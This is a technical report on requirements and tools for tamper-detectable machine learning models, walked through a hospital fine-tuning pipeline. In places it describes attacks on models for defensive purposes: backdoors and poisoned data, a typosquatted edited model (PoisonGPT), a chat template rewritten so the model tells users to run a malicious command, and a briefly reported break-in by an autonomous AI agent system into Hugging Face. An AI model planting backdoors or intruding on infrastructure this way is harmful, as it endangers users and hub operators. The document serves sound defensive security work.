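# Requirements for tamper-detectable machine learning models: file integrity, attested transformations and verifiable lineage

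## The requirements and the pipeline they apply to

A machine learning model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and smaller ones hold the settings and vocabulary needed to run it. Several organisations have usually handled these files before anyone uses the model. One may train the original, another adapt it to a task, a third compress it for cheaper hardware, and a fourth host the download. The model is tamper-detectable if an outsider who holds the files and their records can tell whether someone altered a file, changed the model without recording the change, or skipped, reordered or took over a stage of its production.

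Without such records, a user has little information by which to judge a model. People can read source code and configuration files, but they can't learn how a model behaves by reading its weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspection. (An artifact is any file or set of files that a pipeline takes in or puts out.) Testing helps, but it can't reveal a backdoor, meaning behaviour that an attacker plants to appear on a secret trigger, unless a test includes that trigger.

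People who rent a model over the internet are even worse off because they never have the files. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers carried the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far cheaper open model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models because their outputs followed a different distribution from the expected one. Such a mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, because an honest host may run the right model with a different setup. Audits can also easily miss real fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can save money by substituting a cheaper model on a small fraction of requests, which leaves most answers unchanged. These audits all use a model's answers to guess which model it is, whereas records made during production document how the model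 was made.

### Seven requirements and their origin

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a framework from Intel Labs for tracking a model from data preparation to deployment, and they start from seven design requirements. R1 to R3 concern integrity:

- R1, artifact tampering is detectable. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the artifacts and records against their own expectations, must be able to notice unexpected changes that a compute provider or a hub has made.
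- R2, every model transformation is attested. Each operation that makes a new artifact out of earlier ones, such as fine-tuning, must produce an authenticated record as evidence of the process.
- R3, model lineage is verifiable. A verifier must be able to notice operators who had no authority to act, and stages that ran out of order or never ran.

R4 to R7 are operational requirements: strong isolation of the machines that run the pipeline, owners' control over who sees their data and models, independence from any particular pipeline software, and low computing and storage overhead.

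The integrity requirements predate the current generation of models. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for ordinary software, which many parties also handle between the source code and the installed package. One goal of the framework is artifact flow integrity, which means that when a step uses a file created by the previous step, it must use exactly that file and not a version left over from an earlier run. This is R1 applied to files passed between stages. Another goal, step authentication, allows only parties with explicit permission to perform each step. Supply chain layout integrity requires all the steps to happen in the specified order, with none added or removed, and this became the core of R3.

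Atlas's R2 corresponds only loosely to in-toto's goals. In in-toto, the record of a step is a signed file called link metadata. It is a mechanism for step authentication, because its signature ties the step to a party. Atlas makes the record itself a requirement and covers whether the party had permission under R3. This difference is likely to cause some confusion for anyone comparing a product against the two lists.

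Among the operational requirements, pipeline independence and low overhead also have forerunners in in-toto, whose designers did not want existing projects to have to change their practices. Isolation and controlled disclosure have no forerunners there. They matter because models are often trained on rented machines with confidential data. Torres-Arias and colleagues also want in-toto to degrade gracefully, so that the theft of one key weakens the guarantees without destroying them all. The Atlas list omits this goal, and a designer who works from that list alone should add it.

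### A hospital's model

In the example used throughout the rest of this report, a hospital wants a model to summarise its discharge notes. It chooses an open model, B, with 8 billion weights. Each weight takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights take up 16 GB, split into four 4 GB files. B also comes with a configuration file and a tokenizer (the table used to split text into the units that the model processes).

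A contractor fine-tunes B (trains it further) on D, a dataset of the hospital's own notes, to produce F, which is the same size as B. A quantization service then rounds F's weights from 16 bits to 4 so that the model fits on a single modest graphics card. The result, Q, takes up about 4 GB, plus some scale factors stored alongside the weights. An evaluator tests Q, a hub stores it, and the hospital downloads and runs it.

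| Stage | Operator | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Contractor | B, D | F |
| Quantization | Quantization service | F | Q |
| Evaluation | Evaluator | Q, test questions | Evaluation report |
| Storage | Hub | Q, report | The same files, unchanged |
| Deployment | Hospital | Q | A running model |

A stage is one operation in a model's lifecycle, which in-toto calls a "step". Its operator, or "functionary" in in-toto, is the person or service that carries it out and signs for it. Fine-tuning and quantization are transformations because each makes a new model from an old one. Evaluation doesn't change the model, but the hospital cares just as much about whether it took place. The hospital is the verifier here, and a regulator might be another.

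### Digests, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit in a 4 GB weight file also changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The hospital can therefore record the 32-byte digest today and use it next year to check that the file is unchanged.

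But a digest doesn't show who computed it, so an intruder who replaces a file on a web page can also replace the digest printed next to it. A digital signature links the digest to the contractor through a pair of keys, a private one that the contractor keeps secret and a public one that the contractor publishes. The contractor computes the signature, a short string, from the private key and the digest of F. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the digest. If F changes, the signature no longer matches. Users still need an outside arrangement, such as a certificate authority or a phone call, to confirm that the public key belongs to the contractor.

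B consists of six files, so it needs six digests. A manifest lists all the files in an artifact with the digest of each, and the maker signs the list once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this over separate signatures, because the user has to fetch and check each separate signature and the parts of a model can become mismatched. A manifest also lets a computer hash the files in parallel, and someone who needs only some of the files can check only those. Hashing the manifest yields a single root digest that can identify the whole model in other documents. In records, "the digest of F" refers to this root digest.

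The small files belong on the list as much as the weights do. A chat template, for example, is a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found an uploader who waited some days and then rewrote a model's chat template so that the model would ask users to run a malicious command.

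### Attestations

A bare signature on F shows that the contractor signed F, but not what the signature means, which could be that the contractor made F, tested it or only received it. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a set of specifications for software supply chains, describes a bare signature as a single bit of information whose meaning the two sides must agree on beforehand. An attestation includes the meaning explicitly. Its subject identifies the artifacts by digest, its predicate is the claim about them, and an envelope around both carries the signature.

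CoSAI sorts such claims into three kinds. An integrity claim gives an artifact's digest ("Q has this digest"), a provenance claim describes how it was made ("Q came from F by 4-bit quantization"), and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Each implicitly includes the words "as attested by identity A". R2 requires a transformation record, which is an attestation that names a stage, its inputs, its outputs and its operator. The contractor's record would list the digests of B and D as inputs and the digest of F as output.

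The signature identifies who made the claim and makes later edits detectable, but it does not make the predicate true. CoSAI therefore has the consumer decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then believe the contents. A signer caught making a false claim loses that trust for the future.

### Hash trees and transparency logs

A signer can still sign two contradictory records and show each to a different audience, or discard an embarrassing one. A transparency log defends against this by keeping records in a shared, append-only list, built so that outsiders can detect removals and alterations.

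The structure underneath is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Take four records with digests h₁ to h₄. Join h₁ and h₂ end to end and hash the result to get a. Do the same with h₃ and h₄ to get b. Then hash a and b together:

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(a ‖ b)

Changing any record changes the root. To show that record 3 is in the tree, the log operator only needs to provide h₄ and a. The hospital hashes record 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the root it already has. The size of this inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a proof for a million records contains 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

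The operator signs the current root together with the number of entries. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls this signed snapshot a checkpoint and explains that an operator who has given out an inclusion proof is permanently and publicly committed to that entry. However, an operator could rebuild the entire tree around an altered record and publish a new root. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* therefore advises clients to keep copies of old roots, since without them nobody could detect the rebuilding.

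### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or interfere with, provided the hardware works as designed. It supplies evidence about a running program, whereas everything so far concerns files and statements about files. Spoczynski and colleagues name Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine.

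When the isolated area starts up, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. It can then sign this digest with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement is called a hardware attestation. The attestations described earlier share the name but need no special hardware and rely entirely on the signer's honesty.

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes B inside a TEE in a rented data centre. The hospital receives the hardware attestation, traces its certificate to the manufacturer, and compares the digest in the attestation with that of the training program both sides agreed on. If they match, the hospital knows the right program ran without having to trust the data centre's staff. The program must also hash B, D and F itself and bind those digests to the attestation. Otherwise the hospital knows that the right program ran, but not that the run involved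 B, D and F.

### The threat model

A threat model lists who might cheat, what they can do, and whom the design trusts. Spoczynski and colleagues distrust compute providers, hubs and artifact producers, whether they act alone or collude. The attacker tries to get an honest log service to sign a tampered model or its records, rather than forging the service's signature.

A compute provider runs other people's pipelines on its own machines. In the example, the quantization service and any cloud the contractor rents are compute providers. A provider can plant a backdoor in F by adding poisoned examples to D during data preparation. Even a provider with no ill will towards the hospital could stop training early to save on electricity and still bill for the full run.

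A dishonest hub can distribute a model with another model's signature, hoping that the next stage won't check it. An intruder can also compromise an honest hub. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main hub for open models, and OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. That may well be right, but users without a digest from before the break-in or from another source would have to trust the company.

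A producer may want to get around a regulation, build in a weakness to exploit later, or steal private information. The contractor might train on a second dataset it had no right to use and leave it out of the record.

R1 covers unexpected changes by compute providers and hubs but does not mention producers. If a contractor puts a backdoor into F before computing F's digest, this does not violate R1, and the backdoored file will always match its digest. Atlas tries to catch dishonest producers through lineage instead, by tracking inputs so that undeclared ones can be detected. This presumably works only as well as the tracking does, because an input that enters outside the monitored pipeline leaves no trace.

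Atlas trusts the log operator, the verifier and the model's user. It assumes that the hardware and cryptography work correctly and have no known vulnerabilities, and that a separate key-management system follows good practice. It does not cover physical attacks on machines, side channels (which leak secrets from an isolated processor through signals such as timing), denial of service, or attacks by users on the finished model.

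This requires a lot of trust, some of it unnecessary. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* argues that nobody has to trust a log operator so long as others verify that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, and that all users see the same entries. Trust in whoever attests to training is harder to avoid. Cesarano and Monperrus object that frameworks such as in-toto shift trust from the artifact to the attester, so an attacker who controls the training environment can produce a poisoned model with valid attestations. An honest rerun would not expose the poisoning either, because training seldom produces the same bits twice.

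In-toto instead places the root of trust in the person who defines the steps. Verifiers must know that person's public key, and the attacker must not have the private key. In the example, the hospital can define the steps itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else to do so.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) is more pessimistic and does not assume that signed records exist or can be trusted. It proposes a gate that checks each artifact before it enters a trusted environment and quarantines it if the evidence is insufficient. The hospital will face this problem right away with B. If B's maker published no training records, the hospital can record B's digest and track everything from then on, but it will have to take whatever happened earlier on trust.

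### Why the aim is detection

Nothing described above stops anyone from changing a file. The contractor, the service and the hub all hold full copies on machines they control, and they can alter those copies without the hospital's permission. TEEs are a partial exception because they keep a machine's owner from accessing a running program, but they don't protect the program's output once it leaves the protected area. The hospital still decides whether to load the model, and the requirements give it grounds for refusing.

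For this one user, detecting tampering in time is as good as preventing it, so the timing of the check matters. CoSAI wants consumers to verify a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it from disk into memory, since a file can also change on the hospital's own server. Timing matters for logs too, on a larger scale. Transparency.dev compares them to security cameras in a shop. Someone watching live may be able to stop a thief from leaving, but footage that nobody views until the stock count helps only to reconstruct the theft afterwards. In the same article, it warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs", so someone who understands the entries has to read them.

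Detection also works regardless of motive. Torres-Arias and colleagues list as a threat a product for which some steps were skipped, and note that this can be an honest mistake. If an evaluator mistypes a path and tests last week's Q, the hospital gets an untested model, just as it would if the evaluator had taken a bribe.

A model can pass every check and still be a bad model. Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, and a complete, truthful lineage can include a poisoned dataset. In that case, an investigator can use the lineage to decide where to look and to find other models descended from the same data.

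### Why each requirement needs the others

To check that the right stages happened, the hospital compares the records with the layout, a signed statement made in advance of which stages must be carried out, in what order, by whom and on which artifacts. The layout is the last part of the example, and the table shows what each part detects. It assumes that the hospital got its digests of F and Q from their makers without going through the hub. F′ stands for any model other than F.

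| What goes wrong | Digests only | Digests and records | Digests, records and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub alters Q | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The service quantizes F′ and records F′ | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The evaluator tests an older Q | Missed | Visible, but breaks no rule | Detected |
| A stranger does the quantization and signs for it | Missed | Visible, but breaks no rule | Detected |
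| Nobody runs the evaluation | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The service quantizes F′ and records F | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The contractor replaces an old record with a new one | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A digest covers a file at rest, so comparing the digests of F and Q cannot show whether Q came from F. Signing does not solve this, because a cheating quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest quantizer can sign a genuine one, as Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They also checked whether current public records would let an outsider rebuild a published file bit for bit. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, 198 qualified for the study, and none recorded enough information to do so.

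A transformation record covers the change from one digest to the next. The hospital can check whether the input digest in the service's record matches the output digest in the contractor's record. The records need digests because a record that identified its input only as "discharge-model-final-v2" would match any file with that name.

Records cover only the stages that produced them, so a missing evaluation report looks the same as an evaluation that nobody planned. The layout specifies which records should exist. An evaluation of an older Q violates the layout, because the layout requires a report on the exact artifact that the hospital deploys. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, describes the central purpose of lineage in production as showing that the data, code, configuration and model that passed validation are the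 ones in use. The layout still needs records and digests to show that the pipeline followed it.

An attack on Linux Mint, a free operating system, shows that signing each component of ordinary software does not protect the whole. Attackers broke into a Linux Mint web server and redirected downloads to a modified disk image. According to Torres-Arias and colleagues, every package in the image was signed, and the checksums on the site did not match the image. Because nothing verified the image as a whole, the attackers had a network of a hundred hijacked computers within a couple of hours.

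The three parts together cannot detect the attacks in the last two rows of the table. If the contractor can replace one signed record with another unnoticed, the hospital needs a log that would reveal the replacement. If the service quantizes F′ but writes F's digest into its record, the digests match, the signature is valid and the record satisfies the layout. Detecting the false digest requires evidence about the run itself, either from repeating the quantization and comparing the result or from the hardware that performed it.

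## Making any change to a model's files detectable

To meet R1, the maker of a model signs a manifest of file digests, and each later user recomputes the digests and compares them with those in the manifest. A designer still has to decide which files to include, whose signatures to accept and when to check.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a format for this procedure called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that makes tools for signing software, provides a free program called model-signing that implements OMS.

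In the example, the contractor has just finished F and wants the quantization service to be able to check it.

### From a folder to a signed list

The program first lists every file in F's folder by its path within the folder. F has six files, as B does. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for this step, the program skips the files of the version-control system git by default, and the signer can name others to skip. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a pointer to a file stored elsewhere), unless the signer allows links. Some download tools store a model as links into a shared cache, so an intact model may cause this error.

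Next, the program hashes each file with SHA-256, unless the signer picks BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. The six digests for F's 16 GB are 32 bytes each, 192 bytes in total.

The list then needs a canonical form, meaning one fixed order and one fixed way of writing each entry. Otherwise, two computers could list the same folder in different orders and compute different root digests for identical files.

The program then signs the list and writes a signature file with three nested layers:

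```
Sigstore bundle
    verification material: public key or certificate, log entry
    signing envelope (DSSE)
        signature
        payload: in-toto statement
            subject:   model name, root digest
            predicate: hashing method, skipped paths,
                       path and digest of each file
```

The innermost layer is an attestation that follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. Sigstore's documents differ on where the list of files belongs. *model_signing*, an overview of the library, puts it in the predicate, as above, while *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the README for the October 2025 release, describes the files as subjects. Anyone writing an independent checker should look at real signature files before relying on either description.

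The middle layer is a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). In the code quoted in hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025), the program writes the statement as text, adds a prefix giving the payload's type and length, and signs the result. The prefix stops an attacker from passing off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. The envelope also holds the exact text the contractor signed, so the service can check the signature without reproducing the text byte for byte.

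The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature. For an ordinary key pair, this material is the public key or a chain of certificates, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A signature made through Sigstore's own service comes with a certificate and proof of an entry in a public log.

The contractor publishes the bundle as a separate file, model.sig, next to the model. CoSAI prefers detached signatures because putting signatures inside models would require changing every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

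### Checking the files

The quantization service first specifies whose signature is required. The program checks the signature against that identity, takes the signed list of digests out of the envelope, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. If any digest doesn't match or any file is missing, the whole model fails the check. In Red Hat's demonstration with a small open model from IBM, the signed model passes, but the same command reports a signature mismatch after the model's configuration file is deleted.

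CoSAI recommends a written deployment policy, which can reject a model even if its signature is valid. For example, it can ban pickle, an older file format that can run hidden code when a program loads it.

The service should run the check when F arrives and again just before quantizing it. The hospital should run it on Q after downloading the model and every time it loads it. CoSAI also wants hubs to check models between upload and download, and to consider rejecting any that contain files not listed in the manifest. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates models on Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines.

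The checking program can be faulty. Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, describe a bug in version 1.0 of model-signing. When verification failed, the command-line program also printed that verification had passed, and it exited with the code for success. An automated pipeline that relied on that exit code would have accepted any altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A designer should change one byte of a test model and confirm that the deployment stops.

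### Whole model, files or shards

The simplest manifest has a single digest for the whole model, which CoSAI considers adequate for small models. A mismatch shows that the model changed but doesn't identify which file. With one digest per file, a contractor who corrects a line in the configuration file can keep the other five digests and sign a new list.

The program can cut very large files into shards, 1 GB each by default, and hash several shards at once. F would then need 18 digests, 16 for the weights and 2 for the small files. A 2 TB model would need about 2,000 digests, which take up only 64 kB. BLAKE3 makes sharding unnecessary because it already hashes parts of a file in parallel.

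Hashing takes time in proportion to the size of the model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. They list the model at 8,623 MB, so the slowest function runs at about 0.33 GB per second. At that rate:

| Model | One stream | Up to 16 shards at once |
|---|---|---|
| Q, 4 GB | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
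| F, 16 GB | 48 seconds | 3 seconds |
| A 2 TB model | 1 hour 41 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last column assumes 16 processor cores and storage that can deliver about 5.3 GB per second. With slower disks, reading the files takes longer than hashing them.

For the hospital, a 12-second delay each time a server starts is minor. A slow check would be more disruptive for a company that restarts a 2 TB model on many machines, and its engineers might well turn the check off.

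### Checking weights on the graphics card

Gan and Ghodsi want a check that is fast enough to run every time a model is loaded. They cite a case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which an intern sabotaged the company's models. A check at download would not help against this kind of sabotage from inside. Models usually run on graphics cards (GPUs), and some systems save time by copying the weights straight from storage to the GPU. A check on the main processor would force these systems to use a slower route.

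Sentry hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each of the GPU's many threads hashes one block. The threads then combine the digests as in a hash tree. Sentry has several variants because a loaded model's layers are scattered across memory. One variant copies all the layers into one continuous stretch, which takes 8,623 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Another reads the layers where they are, needs only 54 MB extra, and was the fastest in most tests.

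The fast variant ran 11 to 269 times as quickly as Sigstore's method did on a CPU. The top figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. If the 26 seconds above also refer to SHA-3, checking GPT2-XL on the GPU takes a tenth of a second, and F would take about a fifth of a second. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, at most about 52 times on the GPUs tested, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for that function.

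A third variant produces a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. This helps when a contractor claims to have fine-tuned only the last few layers, because a verifier can confirm that the earlier layers still match the original. The per-layer digests make the signed record larger, up to 294 KB for an image model with 932 layers, compared with 558 bytes for a single digest.

Datasets need a different kind of hash because training programs shuffle their examples. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the digests, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the total. It keeps a separate sum for each source of data. Someone who removes a patient's note from D could subtract that note's digest without hashing the rest again. In tests with small batches, authenticating a set of images took 41% of the processing time when done on the processor and 13% with Sentry.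 For a set of texts, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

These results come from small models. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights, a fifth as many as B, and fits on a single GPU, whereas a 2 TB model would need dozens. Sentry also hashes only the weights, so the hospital would still need OMS for the tokenizer, configuration and chat template. The design also depends on the user's own machine running the check as specified.

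### Whose signature counts

OMS works with several kinds of keys. The simplest is a long-lived key pair that the contractor generates once. Its public key has to reach every user safely, and a thief who copies the private key can sign altered models until someone notices. CoSAI's example of the danger is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got malicious software signed as a genuine product. Keeping the private key in a hardware device makes it harder to copy, and model-signing supports such devices.

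Companies that already issue certificates to their staff and servers can use those instead. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a person or organisation, so users need to know only the issuer's key in advance, though they also have to find out when the issuer withdraws a certificate. A self-signed certificate has no separate issuer to vouch for it, so it offers little more than a bare key.

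Sigstore's own method uses a login instead of a long-lived key. The contractor signs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the account to a new public key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The program then signs the manifest and records the signing event in a public append-only log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the certificate and the proof of the log entry are distributed with the model.

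The identity can also belong to an automated process. If a GitHub pipeline signs F, the certificate names the workflow file that ran. This is better evidence than an employee's email address, because the employee could have signed a file from anywhere. But anyone who can edit that workflow can produce valid signatures, so the repository needs as much protection as a key would.

If the contractor signs by logging in, an attacker has to take over an account rather than steal a key. The log makes a takeover easier to notice, provided the contractor monitors the log for signatures it didn't make. A contractor that doesn't want its work for the hospital to appear in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore.

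Strangers around the world download B, and a named account is much easier for them to check than a key. A key held in hardware may well be simpler for F, because the hospital and its contractor know each other and can exchange public keys in person.

### Signatures that last for years

The hospital may use Q for years, and a regulator may want to check F's signature long after the contractor made it. If someone breaks the signature scheme in the meantime, they can sign an altered manifest and pass it off as the contractor's. The program model-signing uses ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. Newer proposals also use ECDSA, including Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), a draft internet standard that covers models from training data to output.

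Many company certificates use RSA instead, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, which leaves 1024-bit keys little margin. The US standards agency NIST has disallowed new signatures with 1024-bit keys since 2014. Keys in current use are usually at least 2048 bits long, but a hospital may still come across an old certificate and should reject any signature made with a 1024-bit key.

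A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. New schemes are designed to resist one, but because they are new, they may have weaknesses nobody has found yet. Rainbow, for example, was a finalist in NIST's competition to choose quantum-resistant standards and had survived years of expert review. Ward Beullens then showed, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), how to recover a private key at the lowest of its proposed security levels in about a weekend, and NIST did not select the scheme.

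It is safest not to depend on one signature scheme, so the contractor can publish a second signature file made with an unrelated one. SLH-DSA, a US standard since 2024, is suitable because its security depends only on hash functions, which the manifest already relies on. Its signatures are between 8 and 50 kB, which is negligible next to 16 GB of weights. The README for model-signing does not list SLH-DSA as an option, so the contractor would need another tool. The hospital should also store F's root digest in its own records. With that digest, it can still detect a changed file even if every signature scheme in use today fails, as long as SHA-256 remains secure.

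### How the check fails

The most common failure is probably an incomplete manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on systems that sign only some files, such as the weights. The signature didn't cover templates or metadata, so an attacker could change the model's behaviour without touching a signed file. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, open hubs seldom do this because developers treat templates as code they can edit at any time.

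The signer can also create this gap by accident. Since version 1.1.0, model-signing records which files the signer skipped and skips them again during verification. This is convenient for a README, but if the contractor skipped a chat template, anyone could rewrite it later and the check would still pass. The hospital should read the list of skipped paths before it accepts a signature.

By default, a file that isn't on the manifest makes verification fail, but there are good reasons to add files after signing. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's website, ralphbean lists records of how a model was built and inventories of its components as documents that may accompany a signature. The program can ignore unsigned files, but it would then accept any added file, not only these documents. Some loading programs look for optional files by name, such as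 an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model), and could load one that an attacker had added. Keeping later documents in a separate folder is safer.

Even with a complete manifest, a signature on F covers only the files in F's folder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a deployed system may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates as it runs, and that it also depends on software libraries and hardware drivers.

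#### The wrong signer

A valid signature shows that someone signed the files, but the signer may be the attacker. A 2023 experiment shows how easily users could be misled about a model's origin. The security company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The model's other answers stayed almost the same, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark changed by about 0.1 percentage points. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original (*PoisonGPT*, 2023).

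With today's tools, Mithril could have signed the edited model under its own account, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for users who specified EleutherAI as the expected signer. This is why model-signing requires users to supply the expected identity every time. IBM publishes the address it uses to sign its Granite models, along with the command for checking the signature. As with a digest, users should get the expected identity from somewhere other than the page that hosts the model.

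Files with a valid signature from the right signer can also be the wrong version. Suppose the contractor signed an early version of F in March and a corrected one in June. A dishonest hub could keep handing out the March files with their original signature, and every check would pass. The hospital can detect this by comparing the root digest of the files it receives with the one the contractor sent for the June version.

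#### Reused account names

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, described how anyone could register the name of a deleted account and create a model at the old address. Programs that still requested the old model would then download the new one. This could happen even if the owner had transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, because registering the old name again overrode the redirect to the model's new address.

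The team registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model under it, with code that connected back to the team's computer. When Google's Vertex AI service deployed the model, the team gained access to the environment where it ran. The team did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

A user who checked for the original owner's signature or root digest would have caught the swap. But a case study from OpenSSF proposes that hubs confirm uploaders' identities and sign models as they arrive. If such a signature names only the hub account, whoever takes over an abandoned name also takes over the identity. A hub that signs models this way should either never reissue old names or put a permanent account number in the certificate.

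#### Changes after the check

OMS checks files on disk, but the model runs from memory. If a program verifies Q and opens the files a minute later, someone could replace them in between. Loading the files first and hashing the copy in memory, as Sentry does, closes this gap. Even then, the check detects only changes made before it runs. An intruder who controls the server can later alter the weights in memory or attach an adapter, and the files on disk will still match the manifest. The hospital can repeat the check at intervals, but the main way to protect a running model is a trusted execution environment.

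#### Harmless changes

If a colleague merges F's four weight files into one or saves them in another format, the new files have new digests and the check fails, even if every weight stays the same. The check can't distinguish this from an attack. Staff who see many false alarms will learn to ignore them, so the hospital needs a rule for conversions.

One solution is to hash the weights rather than the files that hold them. Sentry's approach should produce the same hash after files are merged, provided the layers keep their order and the numbers keep their type. Quantization would change the hash because it changes the weights, and Liu and Tsai found that even a compiler setting can alter the bytes of a file quantized without tampering. The general solution is to treat every conversion as a transformation, with a new manifest and a record that links it to the old manifest.

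### The first digest

All of these checks compare a file with an earlier version of itself, so they cannot verify the first version. Ordinary software often doesn't have this limitation. Liu and Tsai note that when the Debian project rebuilds the packages in one release of its operating system, over 96% come out identical byte for byte. An outsider can therefore compute the correct digest of such a package from its source code, regardless of who signed it.

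Nobody can check a newly trained model's file by repeating the training, because a rerun would rarely produce an identical file. F's digest is the digest of whatever the contractor's run produced. If malware on the training machine replaces F with a backdoored file F′ just before hashing, the contractor will sign F′ in good faith and every later check will pass. Because the manifest would then protect F′, removing the backdoor later would make verification fail until the contractor signed again.

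Google (2025) acknowledges this condition, since its case for model signing assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The README for model-signing is worded less carefully, presenting the project as a way for users to check claims about a model's integrity and origin themselves instead of trusting whoever trained it. Users can check whether the files have changed since signing, but they still depend on the signer's word for the model's origin.

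The limit matters because many attacks come before the first signature. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that open models have serious supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. Its examples include replacing a model with malware, training it with a vulnerable version of a software framework, and training it on poisoned or restricted data. A signature made after training can expose a replacement but not a bad framework or bad data, because their effects are already in the weights when the contractor computes the digest. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, a slide deck by the same researchers, adapts a standard map of attacks on software by replacing the build step with training. On that map, OMS covers what happens after training, such as an intruder replacing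 a file on a hub.

The contractor can shrink the gap by signing earlier. The Sigstore project aims for training software to sign a model automatically when saving it, so that no unsigned copy is left on disk where someone could change it. Sentry can hash and sign the weights even earlier, while they are still in GPU memory. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. If F's digest differs between the two signatures, the hospital can ask why.

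A signature on F, however early, cannot rule out a dishonest contractor or an unnoticed error in the run. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore go beyond signing finished models and explore how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. For the hospital, that would mean tying F's digest to the digests of B and D.

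## Recording every transformation with its inputs

A manifest ties F's files to the contractor's signature. To tie F to B and D as well, the contractor has to write a transformation record during the run, because nobody can reconstruct the full list of inputs from the finished weights. A contractor could lie in the record, and even an honest one can easily leave something out.

### What a record contains

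| Field | In the fine-tuning stage | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Fine-tuning | The record could describe a training run, a merge or a plain copy |
| Operator | The contractor's training platform | The hospital can't check whether this party had permission |
| Time | Start and finish | An investigator can't match the run to a known break-in |
| Code and environment | Training script, software libraries | An altered script or a vulnerable library goes unnoticed |
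| Parameters | Learning rate, number of passes, random seed | Nobody can repeat the run or notice that it stopped early |
| Input digests | B, D | The contractor could have used another version of either |
| Output digests | F | The record could accompany any model |

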